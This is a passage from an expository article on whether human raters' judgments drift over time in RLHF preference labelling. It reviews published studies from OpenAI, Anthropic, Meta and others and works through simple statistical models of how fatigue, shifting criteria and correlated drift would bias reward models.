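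The reply is convincing for car damage but much weaker when a project wants to know what people find offensive, because correcting raters until they agree removes the differences the project set out to measure. Even when a project needs a single standard, it needs the one it chose, and a reviewer may have moved away from that standard without noticing. Miceli and colleagues recommend recording who settled disagreements and who decided whether labels were correct. If a project also recorded the date and the rater's original label, it could later check whether a reviewer had begun to correct labels they used to accept.

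## What has been measured in raters who compare language-model answers?

No published study seems to have followed individual RLHF raters over weeks or months and measured whether their preferences changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends periodic audits, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit labels for changes in the rater's state. The closest thing to a measurement is a check that OpenAI described in 2020, which covered all its raters as a group.

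### OpenAI's check for drift

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) first had raters score texts from 1 to 10 while the language model was learning from those scores. The scores tended to drift as raters adjusted to the model's changing output. The researchers give no figures for this drift, but it sounds like a contrast effect, in which a text that earned a 7 early on might earn a 5 once better ones were common. The scores had other drawbacks too, and the team switched to asking raters to pick the best of four texts.

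The team still found it hard to keep label quality high over long periods, and often noticed a decline only after training had finished. Gold items also became less useful because they came from the original model, and as the model changed, they began to look different from ordinary items.

Raters also preferred summaries that copied whole sentences, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check. Two raters picked the same summary of a Reddit post 46% of the time, while a rater and a researcher did so 38% of the time. The gap is uncertain given the margins of error, but a shortcut shared by raters, such as favoring copied sentences, could produce a gap like this. We can't tell from these figures whether raters used the shortcut from the start or adopted it as they labeled.

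Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, looked for "labeler drift" directly. In most batches of work, they included control pairs, each with one summary written by a person and one by a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. They tracked how often raters preferred the human-written summary, since a change in the raters' criteria could change this share. The share stayed "relatively constant, within noise".

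This is mildly reassuring, but the check could have missed large changes in individual raters. If half the raters went from choosing the human summary 50% of the time to 60%, and the other half went from 50% to 40%, the overall share would stay the same. The researchers don't report the shares or how many control pairs each batch contained. With 400 pairs per batch, two batches could easily differ by up to seven points by chance.

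The control pairs would also not reveal some changes in raters' taste. If raters gradually came to like longer summaries, they would favour the models trained with RLHF, which tended to write close to the maximum length, but their choices between a human summary and an imitation of similar length would hardly change. The training data also pair human summaries with summaries from at least four successive versions of the imitating model, so improvements in that model could have hidden a change in the raters.

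The researchers also supervised these raters closely. During training, raters saw which summary the researchers had chosen for some pairs, and why. Later, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, and the researchers could show raters the cases where they disagreed. The researchers kept good raters for the whole project and dismissed the worst.

On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers did not break agreement down by how long raters had worked, so we can't tell from these figures whether raters came to agree with the researchers more as they gained experience. Dismissing the weakest raters would also raise average agreement, even if nobody learned anything.

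### Do new raters judge differently from experienced ones?

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They also hired raters who had produced none of the training data, to test whether the model had learned only the first group's tastes. Both groups strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to the older GPT-3's. The new raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, and the training raters 72.6%.

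This comparison is a weak test of the effect of tenure because the training raters and the newcomers differed in more than experience. The researchers had chosen the training raters with a test of how well they recognised harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups, but they did not screen the newcomers.

The researchers also changed the instructions, asking raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The training raters therefore had to switch rules, while the newcomers may have learned only the second set. The researchers don't report how often the training raters agreed at the start, so their agreement may not have changed from the first week to the 72.6% measured later.

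The preference for InstructGPT is also an insensitive test for shifts in raters' standards. Raters chose its answers over GPT-3's 85% of the time. If their standard shifted against InstructGPT by half a logit, they would still choose its answers 77% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues also split the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' labels and tested them on the fifth group's. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose labels they were trained on, so the raters' preferences had a lot in common. But all five groups had worked on the same project, and the test would not reveal a change in preferences that they shared. If everyone began to prefer shorter answers halfway through, for example, each group's labels would contain the same mixture of old and new preferences.

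Splitting the labels by date would test drift better. Researchers could train a reward model on some of the first month's labels, then compare how well it predicts the same raters' remaining choices from that month and their choices from the last month. Both months would need the same kinds of answer pairs.

### Better models and harder choices

Developers usually collect preference labels in rounds, and the model improves between rounds. This makes it hard to separate changes in the raters from changes in the answers they see.

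*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early labels. When the team first vetted its crowdworkers, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data, so drift in a few people could have strongly affected the dataset. The team selected workers mainly for their writing and let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The researchers think the workers' quality "probably improved" during the project, but the group of workers also changed.

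Anthropic's raters compared answers from three kinds of model, each generally better than the one before. The final reward model predicted raters' choices with 74% accuracy for the first kind, 70% for the second and 67% for the third, which the team updated about once a week for five weeks. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the better answers, because it is harder to choose between two good answers than between a good one and a bad one. That probably explains most of the decline, but these figures can't rule out that raters also became less careful, which would have the same effect.

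In one case, the researchers suspect that the raters changed. They estimated each model's strength from how often its answers won, and the estimates were closer together than in an earlier experiment. They mainly blame a change in how the models generated text, but they also suggest that the raters may have had different expectations because they had recently been talking mostly to better models.

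*Llama 2* (2023) reports a similar pattern in the labels Meta collected for its chatbot, in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Raters chose the better of two answers and marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Over time, the share of "significantly better" fell and the share of "negligibly better/unsure" rose sharply.

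Meta's researchers attribute this to better models, which is again plausible. They had also asked raters to write harder prompts as the project went on. But the raters may also have changed how they used the four categories, perhaps because "unsure" is an easy answer when someone is tired. Raters became faster and more familiar with the work, while new ones kept joining. The last four batches contain 55% of the comparisons, so many of the labels may have come from people who had started recently.

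Meta could have tested its explanation by giving the same raters some pairs from the first week again in the last.

A change in how raters used the four categories would matter because Meta trained its reward models on them. For each comparison, the training penalty was

−log s(r_A − r_B − m)

where A is the answer the rater preferred, s is the logistic function and m is a margin that depends on how strongly she preferred it. In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better/unsure". Suppose a rater would once have called an answer "significantly better" but now calls it "slightly better". She still prefers the same answer, but the margin falls from 3 to 1, and the reward model learns a smaller difference between the two.

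Anthropic's team dropped every comparison in which a worker gave the weakest possible preference, so the same kind of drift would have affected which labels reached the reward model. A rater who became more hesitant would have contributed fewer labels, even if she still preferred the same answers.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six more rounds of this kind at Meta. Prompts became more complex as the model improved, and Meta used its quality checks to give raters "systematic, actionable feedback". Meta trained the reward model on labels from all the rounds so far, so those labels would have mixed any old standards with new ones. It also trained the language model directly on preference labels, through direct preference optimisation, but used only the latest batches.

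### Hours, pay and review

Developers' descriptions of raters' working conditions show where drift might arise, but they don't measure it, and raters might describe the same jobs differently. *Cheems* (2025), a paper on building Chinese reward models, gives one of the more detailed accounts. Its 29 professional raters spent eight hours a day on active labelling. Each compared about 40 sets of three answers a day, or one set every 12 minutes, and could look up facts. That leaves time for careful reading, but eight hours is longer than the six-hour shifts that produced the best results among TOEFL raters.

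Two raters on the Cheems project labelled each prompt separately and had to reach 90% agreement. When they disagreed, they discussed the case, relying on the guidelines rather than their personal judgment. If they couldn't settle it, the question went up through two operations teams to the developers of the algorithm. Further reviewers then checked the work. A process like this should keep raters close to a common standard, but researchers can't tell from the final labels how a rater's judgment changed unless the project also keeps her first answers.

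Pay could affect how carefully people work, because those who earn more by working faster have a stronger reason to take shortcuts. Stiennon and colleagues paid their raters by the hour, however many comparisons they completed. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used one platform where they could easily pay by the hour and another, Mechanical Turk, that produced labels much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. They don't report whether the two groups' labels changed differently over time.

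### When one rater scores similar items differently

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied how consistent individual raters are. They argue that many RLHF labels don't reflect genuine preferences, because people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion or form one on the spot. They tested this on two datasets, both of which contain scores rather than choices between two answers. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100.

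The researchers found similar prompts with a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical, and counted two prompts in PRISM as similar at 0.9 or above. They lowered the threshold to 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same prompt twice. They called a similar pair inconsistent if one rater's scores for the two prompts differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation.

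| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same rater | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. In an appendix, the same limit of 0.9 gives 43,933 similar pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The median rater's 56.4% is much closer to that figure than to 19.9%, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain why 54.9% and 19.9% differ. If the larger count includes different answers to the same prompt, many of the "inconsistencies" may just be raters liking one answer more than another.

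The smaller count has the same problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers. In 44 of those 65, the answers also came from the same model. One rater scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases were "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real preference to express. In another 14, they judged that the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. PRISM raters scored answers within whole conversations, so the same words may have deserved a different score in a different conversation. The researchers analysed only cases where the scores differed, so the 44 cases don't show how often raters gave identical answers the same score.

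The PluriHarms rate has a clearer flaw. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought the prompts in four of those pairs should get different scores. For example, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, while its partner, which they considered more harmful, asked what personal details the school keeps about pupils. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results, the rater agreed with the researchers about which prompt was worse and scored it more than 15 points higher.

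The other three pairs are better evidence, because the researchers judged that both prompts asked for the same thing in different words. A rater's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these cases, and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. So a prompt's wording, or a rater's inconsistency, can change the score a lot.

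### Would removing inconsistent raters change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. They used a different measure of inconsistency here. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm, calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, and divided this by how much her scores varied across random sets of the prompts she had scored.

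The researchers found the majority's verdict by repeatedly drawing five raters at random and counting a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above the middle of the scale. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't show how they got from these counts to 18.6%. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while the two counts add up to 28, which is 18.6% of about 150. If the dataset contains about 150 prompts, removing the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of the verdicts. Removing a random half of the raters would probably flip a few close verdicts too.

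The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. If the two halves scored about equally many prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, but the paper's abstract presents the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters.

The measure can also penalise raters for making sensible distinctions. Someone who gives every self-harm prompt a 95 will look much more consistent than someone who gives the mild ones 40 and the graphic ones 95. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters seemed harsher.

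### Why inconsistency is not yet drift

Rater drift is a change in one direction over time, and none of these figures show the order in which raters gave their scores. The rater who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have become more lenient if she gave the scores in that order over several weeks, but the order 50, 100, 10 would show no trend.

A rater whose scores all rose by ten points over two months would also stay under the 15-point limit. Researchers could detect this by subtracting each rater's earlier score for an item from her later score for the same item, then averaging the differences. The average would be ten for this rater, but near zero for one who was only randomly inconsistent.

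### Which datasets could reveal drift?

To measure drift, researchers need to know who gave each label and when. They also need raters to have labeled either the same item twice or comparable items at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items, reworded prompts or dates that their tests require. The table compares these two datasets with other sets of labels.

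| Labels | Rater identified? | Time or order | Repeated material | What the labels could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Yes | Repeats on separate occasions | Some identical answers | Whether a rater's scores for the same answer rose or fell, if each score has a date |
| PluriHarms | Yes | Not used in the analysis | Similar prompts only | How wording affects a rater, and how raters differ |
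| OpenAI's own records of summary comparisons | Yes | By batch | The same kind of control pair in most batches | Whether each rater's choices on control pairs changed |
| Meta's published totals for Llama 2 | No | By week | None reported | Whether raters as a group used the categories differently |
| CIFAR-10H (pictures, not preferences) | Yes | Exact order and response times | None for the same rater, apart from attention checks | Whether a person's accuracy changed within a session |

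Mou and colleagues could see from the order of the picture labels that worker 54 improved over the first few pictures, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then got worse and partly recovered.

PRISM includes 44 cases where a rater gave the same answer different scores, which could support a modest test of whether raters drifted as a group. If the later score was higher in 30 of those cases and lower in 14, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2 times in 100. That would suggest that raters had drifted as a group, although 44 cases are too few to show much about any one rater.

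OpenAI's records may be more useful. The team calculated each rater's agreement with the researchers and compared the control pairs batch by batch, so it must have known who gave each label and in which batch. It could therefore have calculated how often each rater preferred the human summary in the control pairs, early and late in the project. With 200 control pairs per rater in each period, a change of about ten percentage points for one rater would be large enough to distinguish from chance.

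## Which of the older findings should carry over to preference labelling?

There are few direct measurements of RLHF raters, so we rely mostly on older research about examiners, crowdworkers and clinicians, most of whom judged one item at a time. A preference label compares two answers, so a change in the rater can bias it only if the change affects one answer more than the other. A rater who becomes harsher usually lowers her opinion of both answers, but one who starts to care more about length than accuracy may reverse her choice.

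### What a comparison removes

Suppose a rater's private score for an answer is its quality, q, minus her severity, s. When she compares answers A and B, the difference between her scores is

(q_A − s) − (q_B − s) = q_A − q_B

and her severity cancels. If A's quality is 6 and B's is 5, a rater with a severity of 0 scores them 6 and 5. If her severity later rises to 2, she scores them 4 and 3 but still prefers A by one point. The same is true if every rater on the project becomes harsher. OpenAI's team may have benefited from this when it stopped asking for scores from 1 to 10, which had drifted, and asked raters to choose the best answer instead.

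Examination researchers use comparisons partly for this reason. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays in pairs. A Rasch model turned their choices into a ranking with a reliability of 0.97. Whitehouse and Pollitt explain that a judge's bias doesn't matter as long as judges can see differences in quality and share criteria. The high reliability doesn't show that those criteria stayed fixed over the fifteen days of judging, since judges who slowly changed together could still produce a fairly consistent ranking.

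Comparisons should also remove many sequence effects. If a run of excellent answers raises a rater's threshold, it does so for both answers in the next pair. She may still expect the right-hand answer to win because the left-hand one has just won three times. But if the software places answers at random, this expectation adds noise without favouring any kind of answer.

The method assumes that one judgment doesn't influence the next. For most of the judging in Whitehouse and Pollitt's study, the software carried one essay from each pair into the judge's next comparison. A judge who had just rejected that essay might have begun the next comparison with a low opinion of it. This effect would not cancel out, because the other essay had not been in the previous pair.

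### Where severity returns

Severity matters again when a rater scores an answer by itself. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) re-analysed scores from OpenAI's summarisation project. Fifteen raters had scored news summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models. Three raters tended to be harsher than the rest and three more lenient. In the raw averages, the model T5 did best of the models. After a correction for the raters' severity and use of the scale, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

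The differences between raters are clearer than the effect on the ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted their model separately to each source, which may have left the corrected scores on different scales. They call the work a proof of concept. It has no measure of time, so it can't show whether any rater drifted.

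Strength-of-preference scales also reintroduce a threshold, because the rater must decide how large a gap counts as "much better". Suppose she thinks answer A is better than answer B by 1 point. If her threshold for "much better" rises from 0.8 to 1.2 points, she will switch from calling A "much better" to calling it "slightly better", although her opinion of both answers has not changed.

These weaker labels may also be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, using a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" labels were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. The raters' preferences need not have drifted to produce the 68% figure, since a person with a constant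 80% chance of choosing one answer in each pair would repeat their choice that often.

Some researchers infer the strength of a preference from how quickly a person chooses, since fast choices often reflect strong preferences. But a rater who takes 60 seconds per pair in week one and 40 in week eight may just have learned the task. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) handles such differences by ranking response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from one rater or one session. In simulations where groups worked at different speeds, this method needed 61–83% as much data as the standard method to do equally well. Ranking within groups would also keep a project from mistaking practice for stronger preferences, provided it separates early sessions from late ones.

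Pass-or-fail safety labels depend most directly on the rater's severity. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, treat each hate-speech rater as having a threshold for how hateful a comment must be before they label it hateful. If a safety rater's threshold falls by half a logit, a 50% chance that she calls an answer unsafe rises to 62%. She is judging only one answer, so the change doesn't cancel out as it can when she compares two. The problem remains with automatic raters, because Sachdeva and Boudol found that more capable language models tended to have higher thresholds. Upgrading an automatic rater could therefore suddenly change a project's safety standard.

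The older findings on severity should therefore apply almost unchanged to safety labels and single-answer scores, but much less to plain choices between two answers.

### When the rater values different things

Comparing two answers doesn't cancel a change in how much the rater cares about each quality. Suppose answer B is 1 unit more accurate than answer A, and A is 1 unit longer. At first the rater gives accuracy a weight of 1.5 and length a weight of 0.5, so B leads by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 logits and she picks it 73% of the time. Later her weights are 0.9 and 1.1, though she may be no harsher than before. B now trails by 0.2 logits, and she picks it 45% of the time.

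If the project pools equal numbers of early and late labels, B wins 59% of the time. A reward model that fits this figure will put B ahead by ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.37 logits. The table compares this with two ways a tired rater might behave in the second half of the project.

| Second half of the project | B wins in first half | B wins in second half | B wins overall | Learned lead for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
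| No change | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 logits |
| Random answers 30% of the time | 73% | 66% | 70% | 0.83 logits |
| Picks the longer answer 30% of the time | 73% | 51% | 62% | 0.50 logits |
| Weights change to 0.9 and 1.1 | 73% | 45% | 59% | 0.37 logits |

Random answers weaken the preference for B but don't reverse it, so B still wins in both halves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common model of this kind of inconsistency, in which a number β measures how closely each rater's choices follow the difference in quality. Halving β would cut B's chance of winning from 73% to 62%, but B's chance would stay above 50% for any positive β. The model uses the same β for a rater in all contexts, so it doesn't allow for a rater who is less careful in the afternoon than in the morning.

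A tired rater who doesn't check both answers may pick the longer one rather than choose at random, because length is much easier to see than a factual error. This reduces B's lead by three times as much as random choice does. The research on mammograms and tweets suggested that tired people lean towards a default answer. When a rater compares two chatbot answers, the default could be whichever one looks more thorough.

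A length weight of 0.5 is realistic. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people each wrote opening messages and chose the best of four models' replies. Each extra 100 characters in a reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen, an increase of about 0.45 logits. This doesn't prove that people liked length itself, because longer replies may also have contained more useful detail.

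We know less about whether the weight one person gives to each feature changes. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) estimated how different features affected people's choices in seven datasets, after allowing for length. On the public website LMArena, refusals won 31 percentage points less often than other answers. In Anthropic's early data, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing won 14 points less often. This shows that people can value the same feature in opposite ways in different settings. It doesn't show that any one person's weights changed, because the prompts and the people were different.

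In the "rather than" study, the first rater's share of "annoying" labels did not rise overall, but there is a small hint that this rater's judgments changed. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the rater's annoyance was associated with sentences whose subject was "we" in the second batch and not in the first. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the second began, which could have primed the rater. They also tested several features, so one difference could easily be chance.

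### What a reward model learns from mixed standards

A reward model trained on pooled labels has no information about whether a rater was using her old weights or her new ones. Theorists call such missing information hidden context. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), it can include the type of rater, the scoring instructions or the situation. A rater's change over time is also hidden context in this sense.

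*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning combines hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the other answers across all contexts. If the old and new weights both favour B over A, the combined ranking will too, as long as the project makes the same comparisons under both. When the two disagree, strong preferences count for more than weak ones.

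In the example, the early preference for B is much stronger than the later preference for A. If three-quarters of the labels came from the later period, B would still win 52% of all comparisons. The reward model would rank A first only if more than 82% of the labels came from the later period. A developer who wanted the raters' current judgment could therefore collect new labels for a long time and still train the model to rank B first.

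Training can also magnify a small preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which RLHF turned a slight preference for long answers into a much stronger one. A modest change in the weight given to length could therefore affect the finished model's answers more than it affects the labels.

### Why more raters may not help

If raters change in different directions, their changes partly cancel. Suppose a project has 40 raters, and the weight each rater gives to length drifts independently by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The average drift then has a standard deviation of 0.2/√40, or about 0.03.

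If the drifts are correlated, much less cancels. With a correlation of ρ between every two raters, the standard deviation of the average over n raters is

0.2 × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

With 40 raters and a correlation of 0.5 between their drifts, the average drift is typically 0.14. Averaging these 40 raters reduces drift about as much as averaging two independent ones. With 4,000 raters it would still be 0.14, because averaging doesn't shrink the part of the drift they share. A drift of that size would turn an even split between a longer and a shorter answer into about 53.5% to 46.5%. If the 40 raters drifted independently, the change would typically be less than one percentage point.

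Nobody has measured this correlation in RLHF raters, so 0.5 is only an illustration. But raters who read the same guidelines, see answers from the same models and take corrections from the same reviewer could well change together.

### Distressing work and the rater's state

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a specific cause of shared drift. They suggest that raters who do distressing work for a long time may come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately, agree unconditionally with the user's feelings, and delay practical advice. These raters may move between labelling violent or abusive material and comparing chatbot answers, or the prompts in their preference work may describe abuse, self-harm or grief.

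Their model starts with p₀, the chance that a rater in her normal state prefers a given answer. In the shifted state the chance is p₀ + δ, and a fraction f of all labels come from raters in that state. The average chance in the data is then

p = p₀ + fδ

If a fifth of the labels come from distressed raters, and distress raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 points, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%. The reward model then scores the comforting answer 0.12 logits higher, which is ln(0.53/0.47). This shift remains even if the raters are independent, because distress pushes all the affected raters towards the comforting answer. Correlation between raters makes the size of the shift harder to estimate.

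Training can then enlarge the effect. In the ideal case, which real training may not reach, it multiplies the odds of the comforting answer over the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. With λ at 1, the odds rise by 13%. With λ at 0.1, they more than triple.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer answers that validate the user unconditionally.
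- The trained model shows this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models validate more, relative to how often they redirect the user towards advice or help.
- When a user mentions suicidal thoughts, for example, affected models offer support more often and formulaic refusals less often.

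Only the prediction about exposure tests whether raters change, and checking it requires developers' private records. The other four predictions concern finished models, which could behave as predicted for many other reasons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a company would produce much the same pattern if it deliberately trained its model to comfort distressed users.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Research shows that people use their feelings as information when they evaluate things, and that distressed people seek comfort. This suggests that raters who read about suffering all day might come to prefer comforting answers, but they might instead become numb to it and prefer brisk ones.

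The hypothesis is plausible but untested, because the paper has no data on preference raters. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, and its numbers for f, δ and the correlation between raters are only illustrative. It proposes a pilot study that would compare three versions of one open model to check whether its measures of style work, but the pilot could not show what caused any difference.

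Testing a reward model on held-out labels would not reveal such a shift if raters were in the same state when they produced those labels and the training labels. Similarly, OpenAI's test on separate groups of raters could not reveal a change that all the groups shared.

### Long answers, changing models and close review

Preference labelling differs from most older tasks in several other ways, and these don't all point in the same direction.

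A rater who compares two long chatbot answers has to read both, remember the first while reading the second, and perhaps check facts, so fatigue and shortcuts should be more likely than when she labels tweets. PRISM asked models to stay under 50 words, partly to limit fatigue, so it may understate the problem for longer answers. But when a rater spends 12 minutes on each set of answers, as on the Cheems project, her previous judgment should influence the next one less, since Attali found a weaker effect on essay scores when more time passed between scores.

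Experience with comparing long texts is still limited. Egelandsdal and Færstad, who applied comparative judgement to 107 law examination papers, note that there is little evidence on its use in important examinations with a lot of text.

Many preference questions also have no agreed answer that could serve as a gold label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy. Without gold items, raters have less to keep them to their original standard, which suggests they will drift more. The project is also less likely to notice, so more drift will certainly go undetected. This concern applies less to mathematics or programming, where a project can often check which answer is right.

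When the model improves during a project, the rater can seem to have changed. Suppose the rater with weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for length is now comparing answers from a newer model that makes fewer mistakes. B is more accurate by only 0.2 units, while A is still longer by 1 unit. B trails by 0.2 logits (1.5 × 0.2 − 0.5) and wins 45% of the time, as it did when the rater's weights changed. Here her weights are the same as before, and her new labels don't contradict her earlier ones. As Movva and colleagues point out, a dataset can only measure preferences about features that differ between the answers in a pair. As the answers become closer in accuracy, style will decide more of the choices.

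Raters' criteria may also change as models improve. In a study by Shankar and colleagues, people grading language models' output added criteria when they met errors they hadn't expected. An RLHF rater who meets a new kind of error each time the model changes could keep revising her criteria for longer than someone labelling a fixed set of photographs.

A rater will also grow used to the model's style, but we can't predict how that will affect her preferences. Headings, lists and bold text helped answers win on LMArena, and a rater could come to expect this formatting or tire of it. The best evidence on familiarity suggests that people's general principles are fairly stable. Kirk and colleagues asked 530 PRISM participants, two years after they took part, to reread what they had written about how AI should behave. The share who called themselves very familiar with language models had risen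 from 25% to 49%, yet 92% agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences.

That result is only partly reassuring. People tend to stand by their own words when they see them again. Nearly half of the participants edited the statement when they could, although most changes were small. Someone can also keep saying that she wants accurate, concise answers while gradually giving length more weight. The participants didn't rate their old pairs of answers again, so we don't know whether their choices changed.

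Close review should reduce differences between raters and correct individuals who drift. But raters tend to follow a reviewer who drifts, so close review can also make them drift in the same direction. The 40 raters in the earlier example would then look more consistent, but their average would be less reliable.

### Are RLHF raters any different?

There is a good case that the older findings should carry over, since nothing about a chatbot's answer obviously changes how people learn, tire or respond to correction. Comparing two pieces of writing is an old task. Whitehouse and Pollitt's judges each compared at least 150 pairs of essays of up to two pages. Developers have also hired from the same places as earlier researchers. Anthropic, for example, collected most of its early preference data on Mechanical Turk, where Hata and colleagues had found that workers' accuracy stayed steady.

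RLHF raters don't seem unusually inconsistent either. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices nearly as often as the crowdworkers in Abercrombie and colleagues' study, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Some PRISM raters gave the same answer very different scores, but so did the Californian readers who scored two essays a year apart.

This argument is convincing about the kinds of change to expect. New preference raters should get faster and refine their criteria, tired ones should take more shortcuts, and most should respond to specific corrections. The argument is less convincing about how large these changes will be. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that big testing companies use large pools of trained raters, many of whom make a career of it, whereas AI projects often hire smaller groups for temporary work. A few unusual raters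 can therefore affect an AI dataset more than they would exam results.

The steady accuracy of workers on Mechanical Turk may also be a poor guide to preference labelling, because describing and checking pictures left little room for their values to change. Deciding whether a photograph shows a sailboat doesn't require weighing accuracy against length, as comparing two responses can.
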